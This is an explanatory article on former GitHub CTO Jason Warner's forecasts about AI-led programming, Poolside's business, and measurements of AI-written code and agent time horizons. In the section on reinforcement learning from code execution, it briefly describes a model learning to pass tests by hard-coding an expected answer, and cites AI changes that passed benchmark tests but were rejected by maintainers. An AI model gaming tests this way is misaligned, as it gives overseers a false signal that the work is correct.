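# Jason Warner on the future of software developers and the automation of programming

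## Jason Warner, Poolside and the record of his statements

Jason Warner is an American software executive who co-founded the AI company Poolside in 2023. He was previously chief technology officer of GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. Since founding Poolside, he has argued that AI will go from helping programmers write software to leading the work, and that far more people will be able to make software as a result. He expects developers to remain, but their job to be very different.

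Warner has spent most of his career on tools for programmers. At Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of the Linux operating system, he oversaw engineering for desktop and phone products. He was then vice-president of engineering at Heroku, from 2014 to 2017 according to Contrary Research. Heroku runs web applications for developers who don't want to manage servers.

Warner joined GitHub in 2017, the year before Microsoft bought it, and left in 2021. He told Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about Penn State graduates, that he found a stagnant company whose product did little more than store code, and that he wanted to turn it into a complete development platform "infused by intelligence". To add that intelligence, he tried to buy a start-up whose founder, Eiso Kant, already had a working program that could finish a programmer's code. Kant turned him down, but the two became friends through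 the long negotiation. GitHub later built Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Warner was involved as an executive. He said his office worked on Copilot with Nat Friedman, Oege de Moor and a few others, and that it was the office's last project before he left.

He then became a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. According to *Jason Warner*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, he and Kant incubated Poolside at Redpoint before founding it in 2023.

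### Completion, chat and agents

Readers need some familiarity with three kinds of AI tool to follow Warner's forecasts. The tools reached programmers one after another, and each works on source code, the text in a programming language that a computer turns into a program. People typed all source code themselves until a few years ago.

Code completion came first. The model suggests the next few words or lines based on what is already in the file, and the programmer accepts with a keystroke or keeps typing. The programmer still decides what to build and in what order, so each suggestion saves little time. Warner told Dare to Disrupt that the original Copilot saved "milliseconds or seconds".

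With a chat assistant, the programmer asks in ordinary language for something like an explanation of an error message or a function that sorts a list of dates. The answer may be a whole block of code, and Warner put the time saved at minutes or tens of minutes. He added that chat lets people with no programming skill get simple things done. The programmer's work shifts towards describing the problem and judging the answer, though someone still has to move the code into the program, run it and find any faults. Finding those faults mattered a good deal in August 2024, when Warner roughly estimated that AI-written code was 80% correct.

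A software agent takes over much of that remaining loop. It is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, editing files, running programs and reading the results, without a person directing each one. A model alone can only produce text, so an agent also needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions.

Kant and Warner (2025) demonstrated an agent on stage in *AGI*, a talk at the AI Engineer Code conference that November. Kant opened a small database program written in Ada, a language Warner associated with satellites and critical infrastructure, and asked Poolside's agent what the code did. He then typed a single request to convert the database to Rust, a newer language. The agent wrote about 1,150 lines across several files and proposed a command to test them, with a button for Kant to approve it. He started the new program, created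 a table, inserted a record and read it back. The up-arrow key did not bring back earlier commands, so he asked the agent to add that. The agent found an existing library for command history, changed the relevant files, rebuilt the program and wrote a short script to test the result. Kant then rebuilt the program himself and found that the key worked.

Kant wrote none of the Rust. He said what he wanted, granted permission, tried the program and noticed what was missing, which fairly illustrates what an agent leaves to a programmer. But his checks were light. Storing and retrieving one record does not show that the Rust program behaves like the Ada one in every case, and for a satellite someone would have to show that. Permissions also limit what agents can do. Warner, whose company then worked mainly for government and defence customers, told the audience that nobody in those places can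 give an agent unrestricted access to a data source. The demonstration was also given by the people selling the agent, so it is better evidence of how agents work than of how often they succeed.

Warner calls the period of code completion and chat "developer-led, AI-assisted". His main prediction is that this will give way to an "AI-led" period, in which the AI starts the work and a person approves or redirects it.

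### What Warner was selling

Poolside's business was building the models that such tools run on. Warner announced the company in 2023 in an exclusive interview with Newcomer, *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million for Foundation Model Code*. He described Copilot as an "interface" and Poolside as a "subsystem" that Copilot might one day buy. "The only competitor we think about is OpenAI," he said, and he described the goal as "narrow AGI through software and code". Warner generally uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that can do information work equivalent to a person's. Redpoint, his own firm, supplied $20 million of the $26 million.

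In early 2024 Warner pitched Poolside on SuperDataScience, a podcast on data science and AI. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model available, but compared it to a Toyota Camry, a sensible family car, that developers were using for farm work. Poolside, he said, was building the pickup truck. Its model would train on high-quality code and learn from running the code it wrote. Corporate customers could install it inside their own systems and tune it on their own code, which Poolside would never see. He called the market for software effectively unlimited, and argued that sales would let Poolside fund its pursuit of AGI without depending on a giant backer.

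Warner's forecasts and his sales claims for Poolside come from the same conversations, sometimes from the same answers. When he described to SuperDataScience what AI-led work would feel like, he described a developer logging in to Poolside. Readers can usually distinguish the two. A statement about what programmers everywhere will be doing in some years is a forecast, which events can confirm or refute. His promise in that interview that Poolside's model would be "orders of magnitude better" at code was a sales claim, and he offered no measurements to support it.

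Developers were Poolside's users, so Warner had a commercial reason to tell them both that the tool would be very powerful and that they would keep their jobs. He also sits on the board of Atlassian, whose products software teams use to track their work. These interests don't make him wrong, and he says he already held the view in 2017, years before he had a company to promote. The attempt to buy Kant's start-up fits that account, although the story comes from Warner himself.

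Investors had put $626 million into Poolside by June 2025, according to Konrad (2025) in *'Alien Intelligence'*, an article for the business publication Upstarts Media. The founders would not give Konrad sales figures or name a customer.

Poolside's product took longer than Warner had said it would. In early 2024 he was aiming to launch in the second quarter of that year, though he warned that the scramble for AI chips might upset the plan. In November 2025 he told a conference audience that almost none of them could have tried Poolside's models, and promised a public release "very early next year". In April 2026 Poolside released two models, Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1, along with a coding agent. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and XS.2 is small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The delay is some reason to treat Warner's dates as loose, though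 one company's late product is weak evidence about the pace of a whole industry.

Computing power was the harder problem, as Warner had expected. In August 2024 he told Dare to Disrupt that OpenAI had proved that scale matters, which put Poolside on a "treadmill" of ever larger clusters of chips. He was proud that Poolside was one of fewer than 15 companies in the world with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's top chips in one cluster. In October 2025 he and Kant announced Project Horizon, a two-gigawatt data-centre campus in West Texas. The American Public Power Association reported that their partner CoreWeave would also provide more than 40,000 newer Nvidia chips from that December. Kant told the November audience that computing power had been the missing ingredient and that Poolside now had it. But Poolside could not raise the $2 billion it needed within a six-week deadline and lost the cluster.

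In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the in-house system with which Poolside automated the training and testing of its models. Poolside can still sell the system to others. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and is investing a further $1 billion in what remains of the company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. These terms come from a letter to Poolside's investors, which Cristian Dina summarised for The Next Web in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026). Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire" (buying a company to get its employees), and that it would pass the $6 billion on to them by the end of 2027. Nvidia had already made similar arrangements with two hardware companies, Groq and Enfabrica.

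Financially, the deal was a very good result. Forkast puts Poolside's previous valuation at $3 billion, a quarter of the new one. The deal is less clear as a test of Warner's ideas. His forecast is about how the world will make software, and it could come true entirely through models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The deal does count against his narrower bet that a company starting from software could earn enough to fund its own development of AGI. According to AI Engineer's company profile *Poolside*, last checked on 28 August 2026, Poolside had reportedly stopped building frontier models, the most capable kind, and had not disclosed what it would do instead.

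Warner and the other two founders stayed at Poolside rather than going to Nvidia, but accounts of his title differ. He began as chief executive with Kant as chief technology officer, and by October 2025 the two were co-chief executives. In reports of the Nvidia deal, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, still calls Warner co-chief executive, as does AI Engineer. Dina and Open Source For You call Kant chief executive, and Open Source For You calls Warner co-founder. Warner was most likely still co-chief executive at the end of August 2026, when Poolside was a much smaller company with no announced plan. Project Horizon now belongs to a separately named business, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026), which calls the campus its flagship.

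### The dated record

Warner has made his predictions almost entirely on podcasts and conference stages, so his exact wording matters and is not always easy to get. What follows draws mostly on full transcripts of the SuperDataScience and Dare to Disrupt interviews and of the 2025 talk with Kant. Konrad's article draws on two interviews with the founders, but all except the opening is behind a paywall. The ai-PULSE speaker page, *Jason Warner*, gives the title of his late 2023 conference talk as "The future of software is AI, the future of AI is software". The show notes for a 2024 episode of the podcast 5 Year Frontier list "software that writes itself" among the topics. Warner also appeared on the podcasts AI Native Dev and Chain of Thought, at a Fortune conference, and on theCUBE, which films interviews with technology executives.

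| Date | Occasion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Newcomer, on Poolside's first funding | Short article with quotations |
| Late 2023 | ai-PULSE conference talk | Session title |
| Early 2024 | SuperDataScience | Full transcript |
| 2024 | 5 Year Frontier | Podcast with show notes |
| August 2024 | Dare to Disrupt | Full transcript |
| August 2024 | AI Native Dev | Podcast |
| December 2024 | theCUBE | Interview |
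| May 2025 | Fortune conference | Conference appearance |
| May 2025 | Chain of Thought | Podcast |
| June 2025 | Konrad, for Upstarts Media | Article, mostly behind a paywall |
| November 2025 | Kant and Warner, at AI Engineer Code | Full transcript, without speakers' names |

In the 2023 material, Warner describes what he wanted to build but says little about what would happen to programmers. His detailed forecasts start with the SuperDataScience interview. No interview or talk by him from 2026 has come to light, so it is unclear whether the Nvidia deal or that year's progress in AI changed his mind.

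The November 2025 talk also needs care because it has two speakers and the transcript does not mark who says what. The conference's summary attributes the talk's boldest prediction, that agents will work for days at a time, to Kant. It would be a mistake to count that prediction as Warner's, although he was on stage and did not object.

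## How much software AI would write, and for whom

Warner divides the history of programming into stages by who does the work. In AI Native Dev's *From building CoPilot as GitHub CTO to building a code foundation model*, a podcast episode from August 2024, he said that people wrote every line of code until June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot. That date is slightly oversimplified, since Kant's start-up already had a code-completion program when Warner tried to buy it, but Copilot made such tools common.

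The "developer-led, AI-assisted" stage came after Copilot, and Warner thought the world was still in it that August. He also thought the models of the time were better at explaining code than writing it.

In the AI-led stage, the software starts work without being asked. In an example Warner gave SuperDataScience, a developer logs in to Poolside at work and sees all her outstanding jobs in one view, including tickets (written requests for work) and pull requests (code changes that colleagues must approve). The AI has already "taken some liberties". It has split a large ticket into smaller tasks. It has also detected that a colleague rejected one of her pull requests and revised the code to address the objection. She only has to answer a prompt asking whether to resubmit it. Warner said the tools would have to earn people's trust before they worked like this.

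Warner also expects that people who aren't developers will be able to assist the AI. He told Dare to Disrupt that an "AI led, dev assisted" world would give way to one where "I let anybody assist it". In *Future of Coding With Graphite CEO Merrill Lutsky*, a newsletter for his podcast 5 Year Frontier, Darling (2025) summed up Poolside's goal as "request in, deployable software out".

Warner's labels vary between interviews, which can be misleading. On SuperDataScience he used "AI-led, human-assisted" both for the developer approving a revised change and for a world where almost anyone can make software. Those are very different predictions. AI could take over most of the work inside software companies while everyone else kept buying programs from them, or amateurs could start making huge numbers of small programs while professionals worked on large ones much as before.

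### What "90% of software" means

Warner's best-known number comes from that early 2024 interview. He predicted, without giving a date, that AI would eventually be so capable that "90% of people in the world can write 90% of software" just by talking to it in ordinary language.

Warner was talking about which programs people would be able to make, not forecasting that AI will write 90% of all code. The share of programs that AI makes possible can differ greatly from the share of code it writes. Suppose the world has ten programs. Nine have 1,000 lines of code each, and the tenth, a banking system, has 91,000, for a total of 100,000 lines. The table shows two ways the work might be done.

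| Who writes the code | Programs a non-programmer can make | Lines written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs have AI write the nine small programs; programmers write the banking system by hand | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9,000 of 100,000 (9%) |
| Programmers write the small programs by hand; engineers have AI write nine tenths of the banking system | 0 of 10 (0%) | 81,900 of 100,000 (82%) |

Warner's forecast about software is right in the first case, even though AI writes less than a tenth of the code, and completely wrong in the second, where AI writes most of it.

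Warner didn't say whether he was counting programs, lines or something else. He probably meant programs, because he expected most of the growth to be in simple software. He told Dare to Disrupt that low-complexity software was "just going to explode". His figure of ninety per cent of the world's population is harder to take literally, because that is more than seven billion people, including small children and people who have no computer. The figure probably means "nearly everyone". He also said only that they *can* write software, not that they will.

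Warner does not appear to have ever given a percentage for the share of code that AI writes. The closest he came was telling Dare to Disrupt that AI was writing "a lot" of software by any metric. Darling, not Warner, wrote that AI contributed to 40% of code production. The figure appears without a source in Darling's own outlook, in the July 2024 newsletter about Warner's episode of 5 Year Frontier. SiliconANGLE's *AI's domain-specific shift* (2024) summarises Warner's December 2024 interview with theCUBE, which was mostly about why a model should specialise in software, and gives no such figure either.

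### Throwaway programs and billions of makers

Warner calls programs that AI writes on the spot for one purpose "ephemeral software". If one sentence is enough to make a program, people have less reason to keep it. He told Dare to Disrupt that he found this idea more interesting than autonomous software, which was more fashionable at the time.

His main example was network security. Today, when a large company's defences detect a possible attack, they alert a person, who decides how to change the network. Warner expected AI to write a small piece of code to make the change, run it, and discard it once the threat had passed. He also said AI could write code for two systems that need to exchange information once, and nobody would need to maintain it afterwards. He pointed out that computer networks already discard messages after delivering them, and he thought software would also be discarded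 after use.

Darling gave a more everyday example in his newsletter on the episode. Someone who wants to analyse sales data would describe the analysis and have AI write a program for it, instead of searching for a suitable product. Warner calls this "full program synthesis", meaning that the AI does all the development from a plain-English request. Darling thought it would threaten companies such as Salesforce, whose customers stay partly because switching is expensive.

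The comparison with network messages is weak because a network can safely throw messages away only when the rules for sending them are fixed and well tested. Engineers have tested those rules for decades, whereas ephemeral code would be new each time. A program may respond to an alert faster than a person, but if it misreads the alert, it could cut a hospital off from its own records in a second. Warner called correctness the "single most important challenge" and said that solving it would require better models, faster ways of verifying code, and moving the checks that companies now run before a release into the models. He expected this to take years of engineering work. A chart of last month's sales would need much lighter checks, so ephemeral software will probably spread first in uses like that.

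Warner also expected cheap, disposable programs to raise the number of people who make software from 100 million to "billions", a prediction that supplied part of the title of 5 Year Frontier's *AI eats software, specialized models win, billions of coders, synthetic data*. His 100 million must include many people who write code only now and then, because Darling's newsletter put developers at 0.3% of the world's population, or about 24 million people. The forecast is easier to meet if making software is defined loosely. There may soon be billions of makers if the term covers anyone whose question a chatbot answers by writing and running a few lines of code, even if they don't realize they are making anything. The forecast is much more demanding if it counts only people who end up with a program that they meant to make and that does a job for them.

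By May 2025, Warner and Kant expected the "surface area of software" to expand a thousandfold, according to the episode notes for Chain of Thought's *First Code, Then AGI*. That number is hard to check because "surface area" could mean programs, lines of code, users or the range of things that software does.

### From source code to intentions

Warner also told AI Native Dev that code had been the most important artifact in a software project until Copilot, because it was what developers worked on. He expected the intentions behind the code, meaning a description of what the program is supposed to do, to matter more in future. If AI can produce new code from that description whenever someone needs it, the description is more worth keeping than the code.

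Warner thought some people would never look at code. They would describe an application and get running software, much as people describe a picture to the image generator Midjourney. If the program broke, they would ask the AI what had gone wrong and let it try fixes until one worked. He thought this was good enough for a lot of simple software.

He was less sure about the rest. A minute after saying that intentions would matter more, he said he still believed source code was the most important thing and would always be around. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he meant the second as a description of 2024. He may have been thinking of Heroku, where he said the standard way of putting a program online worked about 80% of the time, and otherwise customers needed an "escape hatch" to set things up themselves. AI systems would need one too, he said, or their users would be stuck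 in "a box that you don't understand".

Warner made the best argument against putting intentions first earlier in the same conversation, while discussing a different subject. He said a misplaced comma in a sentence rarely matters, because people read past it, but a misplaced comma in code can change what the program does. Ordinary language is less exact than code. "Cancel the order if the customer doesn't pay" leaves open how long to wait and whether part-payment counts. If the person describing the software doesn't settle those questions, the AI will settle them in the code. That may be fine for a hobby project, but a bank would want to know what the AI had decided, so it would need either people who read the code or a description so detailed that it was nearly code. Warner accepted in 2024 that there was "a long way to go" before AI could turn a full written specification into a finished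 product.

### Amodei and Krishna on AI's share of code

Other executives made the forecast that people often attribute to Warner. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed that same month and put the figure at 20 to 30%. He accepted that AI could handle some simple programming, but thought it would contribute nothing to an equal amount of complicated work.

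Both men had a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic makes coding models, while IBM earns a good deal from consulting and from the kind of old, complicated systems that Krishna thought would resist AI. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would be able to write complicated software. Warner's forecast doesn't depend on the answer, at least in the short run, because he had excluded a tenth of software as too hard for the general public. In the first row of the table above, Warner is right about software and even Krishna's estimate is too high.

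### What people have counted

The most careful measurement comes from Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues, who published it in *Science* in January 2026. They estimated how many of the functions (self-contained pieces of a program) on GitHub came from AI. Developers rarely label AI-written code, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it, a method they explained in a preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025).

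The researchers used functions in the programming language Python from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, as examples of human work, and had AI generate similar ones. An existing model, GraphCodeBERT, turned each function into a list of numbers reflecting its wording, its comments and how data moved between its variables. The classifier learned from those numbers to tell human code from AI code. The researchers then applied it to more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 160,000 developers. They analyzed all the Python commits of the American developers in the study and random samples from five other countries, which Corvinus University lists as China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

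AI wrote an estimated 29% of new or substantially changed Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates the estimate to the end of 2024, though people often quote it as a figure for 2026 because of its publication date. Agents of the kind Kant demonstrated were not yet in wide use in 2024. The estimate also leaves out other programming languages and companies' private code. A classifier that learned human style from 2018 code could mistake newer human habits for AI, or miss AI code that a person had reworked.

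The researchers also estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly code output by only 3.6%. AI wrote more than a quarter of the functions, but most of those seem to have replaced code that people would have typed anyway. A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that the amount of software will explode as Warner expects.

Companies have reported widely different figures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in some of its projects. By January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped writing code themselves, according to Fortune's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). Two weeks later, after both companies released models that could write, test and debug code with very little help, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude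 spark coding revolution* (2026) reported that developers elsewhere were also abandoning traditional programming.

At about the same time, the research firm SemiAnalysis made a much smaller estimate, attributing 4% of all GitHub commits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It predicted that the share would reach 20% by the end of 2026. The interviewer in *Head of Claude Code* (2026), a podcast transcript, cited both numbers to the engineer who runs the product.

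| Who | What the figure covers | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues | Python functions by US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Nadella | Code in some Microsoft projects | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| Engineers in Nolan's article | Their own code at Anthropic and OpenAI | January 2026 | 100% |
| SemiAnalysis | GitHub commits by Claude Code alone | Early 2026 | 4% |

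These numbers can all be right. Part of the gap exists because the tools improved a great deal between the end of 2024 and early 2026. Much of the rest comes from whose work is counted. Engineers at an AI company have the newest models, strong reasons to use them and colleagues who can fix them. GitHub holds the work of students, hobbyists and firms that have hardly started with AI. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers only one product, so the share for all AI tools together must be higher. It is a share of commits, so a one-word correction counts as much as a thousand new lines.

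"Written by AI" also has no agreed meaning. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it, one company may count the whole passage as AI-written and another may count none of it. Companies that sell coding tools have an obvious reason to choose the broader definition. The definition matters less for the engineers who told Fortune that they had stopped writing code, because they said AI wrote all of it, but they were among the most enthusiastic users of these tools.

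Amodei's forecast almost certainly missed its date for the industry as a whole. The share of code written by AI would have had to rise from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 90% by September 2025, and even in early 2026 a developer who no longer wrote code was still newsworthy. Among the keenest users of the best tools, the forecast was late by months at most. Krishna's figure described early 2025 fairly well and agrees well with Nadella's and the *Science* study's, but it has proved a poor forecast.

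Evidence from later in 2026 supports the same conclusion. In September David Heinemeier Hansson, the chief technology officer of the software company 37signals, told a conference that writing code by hand no longer made economic sense for the vast majority of programmers. He expected this to be true of virtually all of them by the end of the year. The investor Tunguz quotes the speech in *Do We Grow Software or Do We Design It?* Hansson was judging costs, and many programmers may keep writing code by hand for a while after it stops making economic sense. OpenAI's advertising product, which the company built without human-written code, is a more concrete case. It shows that a company can now make a commercial product this way, at least if it also makes the model. This makes Krishna's expectation that AI would contribute nothing to complicated work look hard to defend.

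### People who don't program

All of these figures cover people who already write software for a living or at least keep code on GitHub. The more distinctive part of Warner's forecast is that everyone else will start writing software too, and the figures provide almost no evidence on whether they have.

The little evidence from developers was discouraging at first. Warner told SuperDataScience that AI was like a power tool in the hands of a senior developer but could be "disastrous" for a junior one. The *Science* study found that newer developers used AI more, but experienced ones got almost all the gains in output. Wachs told Corvinus University that many people had expected AI to help beginners catch up, but that "the gap is widening, not closing". If beginners got so little out of the tools of 2024, people with no training probably got even less, except on very simple jobs.

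Agents have since removed some of the obstacles by putting the code in place and fixing it themselves. Several companies now sell such tools to the public. One is Replit, whose co-founder Amjad Masad gave an interview to Platformer. Replit began as a website where beginners could run code without installing anything, and it now offers an AI tool that writes the software.

Good counts of the people who make software this way are hard to find. A company's total of registered users includes professional programmers and people who tried the product once and gave up. Many of the programs never reach GitHub, and ephemeral ones leave nothing to count. A better test would be to survey ordinary adults each year and ask whether they had made a program and then used it, and whether they could have made it without AI. Even that would miss people who could make software but don't want to, and there may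 be many of them. Most people who own a spreadsheet program have never written a complicated formula in it, and only part of the reason is that formulas are difficult.

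## When software agents would work on their own

How much an amateur can make depends on how much an agent can do without someone who understands code. Warner was cautious about this in August 2024, telling AI Native Dev that people kept describing AI tools as junior developers, but "none of these things are junior developers", because a programmer still had to sit at the keyboard. He believed that somebody would eventually ask for a copy of Twitter and get one, but he called that a "Holy grail" and said much supporting machinery would have to come first.

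That same month he told Dare to Disrupt that what he called autonomous software "will happen in a couple of years". He didn't define the term, which could mean an agent that finishes a job without supervision, or one that also decides which jobs need doing, as in his AI-led stage.

At a Fortune conference in London in May 2025, Warner said he believed AGI, which he defines as AI that can do a person's information work, could arrive within three years (Pringle, 2025, *Every young worker can have an ‘infinitely patient, senior’ leader*). He added that the definition "doesn't mean replace". Because it describes what AI is able to do, AI could meet it while most companies were still deciding whether to buy the system.

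| Said | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Autonomous software in "a couple of years" | About August 2026 |
| August 2024 | Software around models falls away as models improve | No date |
| August 2024 | "Ridiculous" progress over five to ten years | 2029 to 2034 |
| May 2025 | AGI, in his sense, within three years | May 2028 |

### Why software would come first

Warner expected AI to reach human-level reasoning and planning in software before any other field, mainly because a computer can check code in ways it can't check a poem. A program has to follow the grammar of its language, it has to run, and it usually produces an error message when something goes wrong. Programmers have also published a huge amount of open-source code for models to learn from. And he thought they would accept AI fairly readily, since their tools change every five or ten years anyway.

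Poolside built its training method on this idea. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward instead of having it imitate examples, and Poolside's version, reinforcement learning from code execution feedback (RLCEF), takes the reward from running the code. Warner told AI Native Dev that nearly half the company worked on it. A small example shows the steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as writing a function that returns the median of a list of numbers.
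2. It writes several attempts. A careless one sorts the list and returns the middle item. A careful one also averages the two middle items when the list has an even length.
3. A computer runs every attempt on lists with known answers: 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2.
4. The careless attempt fails on the longer list and scores 0. The careful attempt passes both tests and scores 1.
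5. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write code like the careful attempt.

In a common form of the last step, the program compares each score with the average for the group. If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four pass or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails. Warner also valued the method as a source of new training data, because he thought all AI companies had access to much the same web pages and code.

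The tests in this example would not check what the function does with an empty list, whether the code is readable, or whether the person who asked for a median needed an average. A model can also learn to pass the tests without computing a median, for instance by returning 2.5 whenever it receives 4, 1, 3, 2. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of their projects' conventions.

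Even so, Warner's reasoning has held up well. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 podcast episode, Kant recalled that few people shared Poolside's faith in reinforcement learning when the company started, and said that using it on code was no longer novel. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures of AI progress but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify, which is roughly what one would expect from Warner's argument.

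### What had to improve

In 2024 Warner estimated that AI-written code was about 80% correct. That was good enough for an assistant but poor for an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, an agent finishes a ten-step task properly only about 11% of the time. If it can test each step perfectly and try up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole task about 92%. Real tests are imperfect, and an agent that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again. Still, the improvement from testing and retrying explains why Warner listed faster verification alongside better models as a condition for autonomy.

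He had also noticed that a model's answers seemed to get worse as a conversation grew longer and the model had more to take into account, though he admitted this was a gut feeling. If he was right, models of that time were weakest on the long jobs that an autonomous agent would need to do.

His remaining technical condition was that the checks companies run before releasing software should move into the models. He imagined a system that would confirm that its code ran and followed the company's rules before showing it to anyone, though he said the industry had not yet explored this. Models have since become better at deciding to check their work, and the notes to Kant's Latent Space interview suggest that persistence, verification and backtracking may matter more than raw intelligence. But the compilers and tests that do the checking are still separate programs, and probably should be, because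 running the code is better evidence than a model's prediction that it will run.

Warner thought people would trust agents only if they could see the work. He compared this to a ten-point question at school, with two points for the answer and eight for the working. Asking a model to explain itself afterwards was not enough, he said, because the explanation might be a rationalisation. Once people had seen enough good working, he expected the tools to hide it and people to rely on the output. That last step is risky because a good record on past tasks is weak evidence about a harder task or a new model, and people who no longer see the working are less likely to notice a problem.

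Kant and Warner's Ada-to-Rust demonstration in November 2025 shows how far these conditions had been met on a small job. The agent displayed its changes as it made them and reported ten completed tasks. Warner still asked, "Do we know if this works yet?", and Kant had to run the program himself to find out.

One successful query could not show that the two programs always behave alike, because Ada and Rust differ in ways that it would miss. When a whole number grows too large for the space set aside for it, an Ada program normally stops with an error, but a Rust program built for release continues by default with the wrong number. A line of code that looks like a faithful translation could therefore corrupt a record years later.

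A better check would feed thousands of varied inputs to both programs and compare the results. An agent could do much of this itself, because the old program supplies the expected answer each time. This makes translation unusually well suited to autonomous work, since entirely new software has no old program to be compared with.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of what agents can do alone come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, have a model attempt them, and fit a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write such a curve is

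p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is exactly half when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. The model will be reliable only on much shorter tasks. If k is 1, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, though the agent may finish it much sooner.

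Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated in January for models since 2023. METR needed the new tasks because the latest models could already do most of the old ones.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

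The tasks behind these horizons also cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and METR can score them clearly. Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that chose its own work, as Warner imagined, would need a good deal of such judgement.

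### Benchmarks and everyday work

Critics say such results greatly overstate what agents do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he used a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. When he matched individual models instead, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's.

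Naam attributes the gap to the choice of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work has fewer of those. This seems right, but his numbers probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and not a METR measurement. METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success, and with k equal to 1 that would be less than seven hours at 80%. Using that figure would cut the 133-fold gap to about a quarter of its size, which is still very large. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

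METR had itself found a reason for doubt in 2025, when it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they believed it had.

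This result is consistent with the time horizons. The developers already knew their code, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would, and they spent time writing requests, waiting and correcting the answers. Their projects also had standards that automatic tests didn't cover. The trial shows that success on isolated tasks doesn't necessarily save time in a real project, and that even experts can be wrong about whether it has.

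METR's more recent findings suggest the tools have improved a great deal. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in this pilot worked without AI, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 trial.

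METR also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and give a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall rate. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

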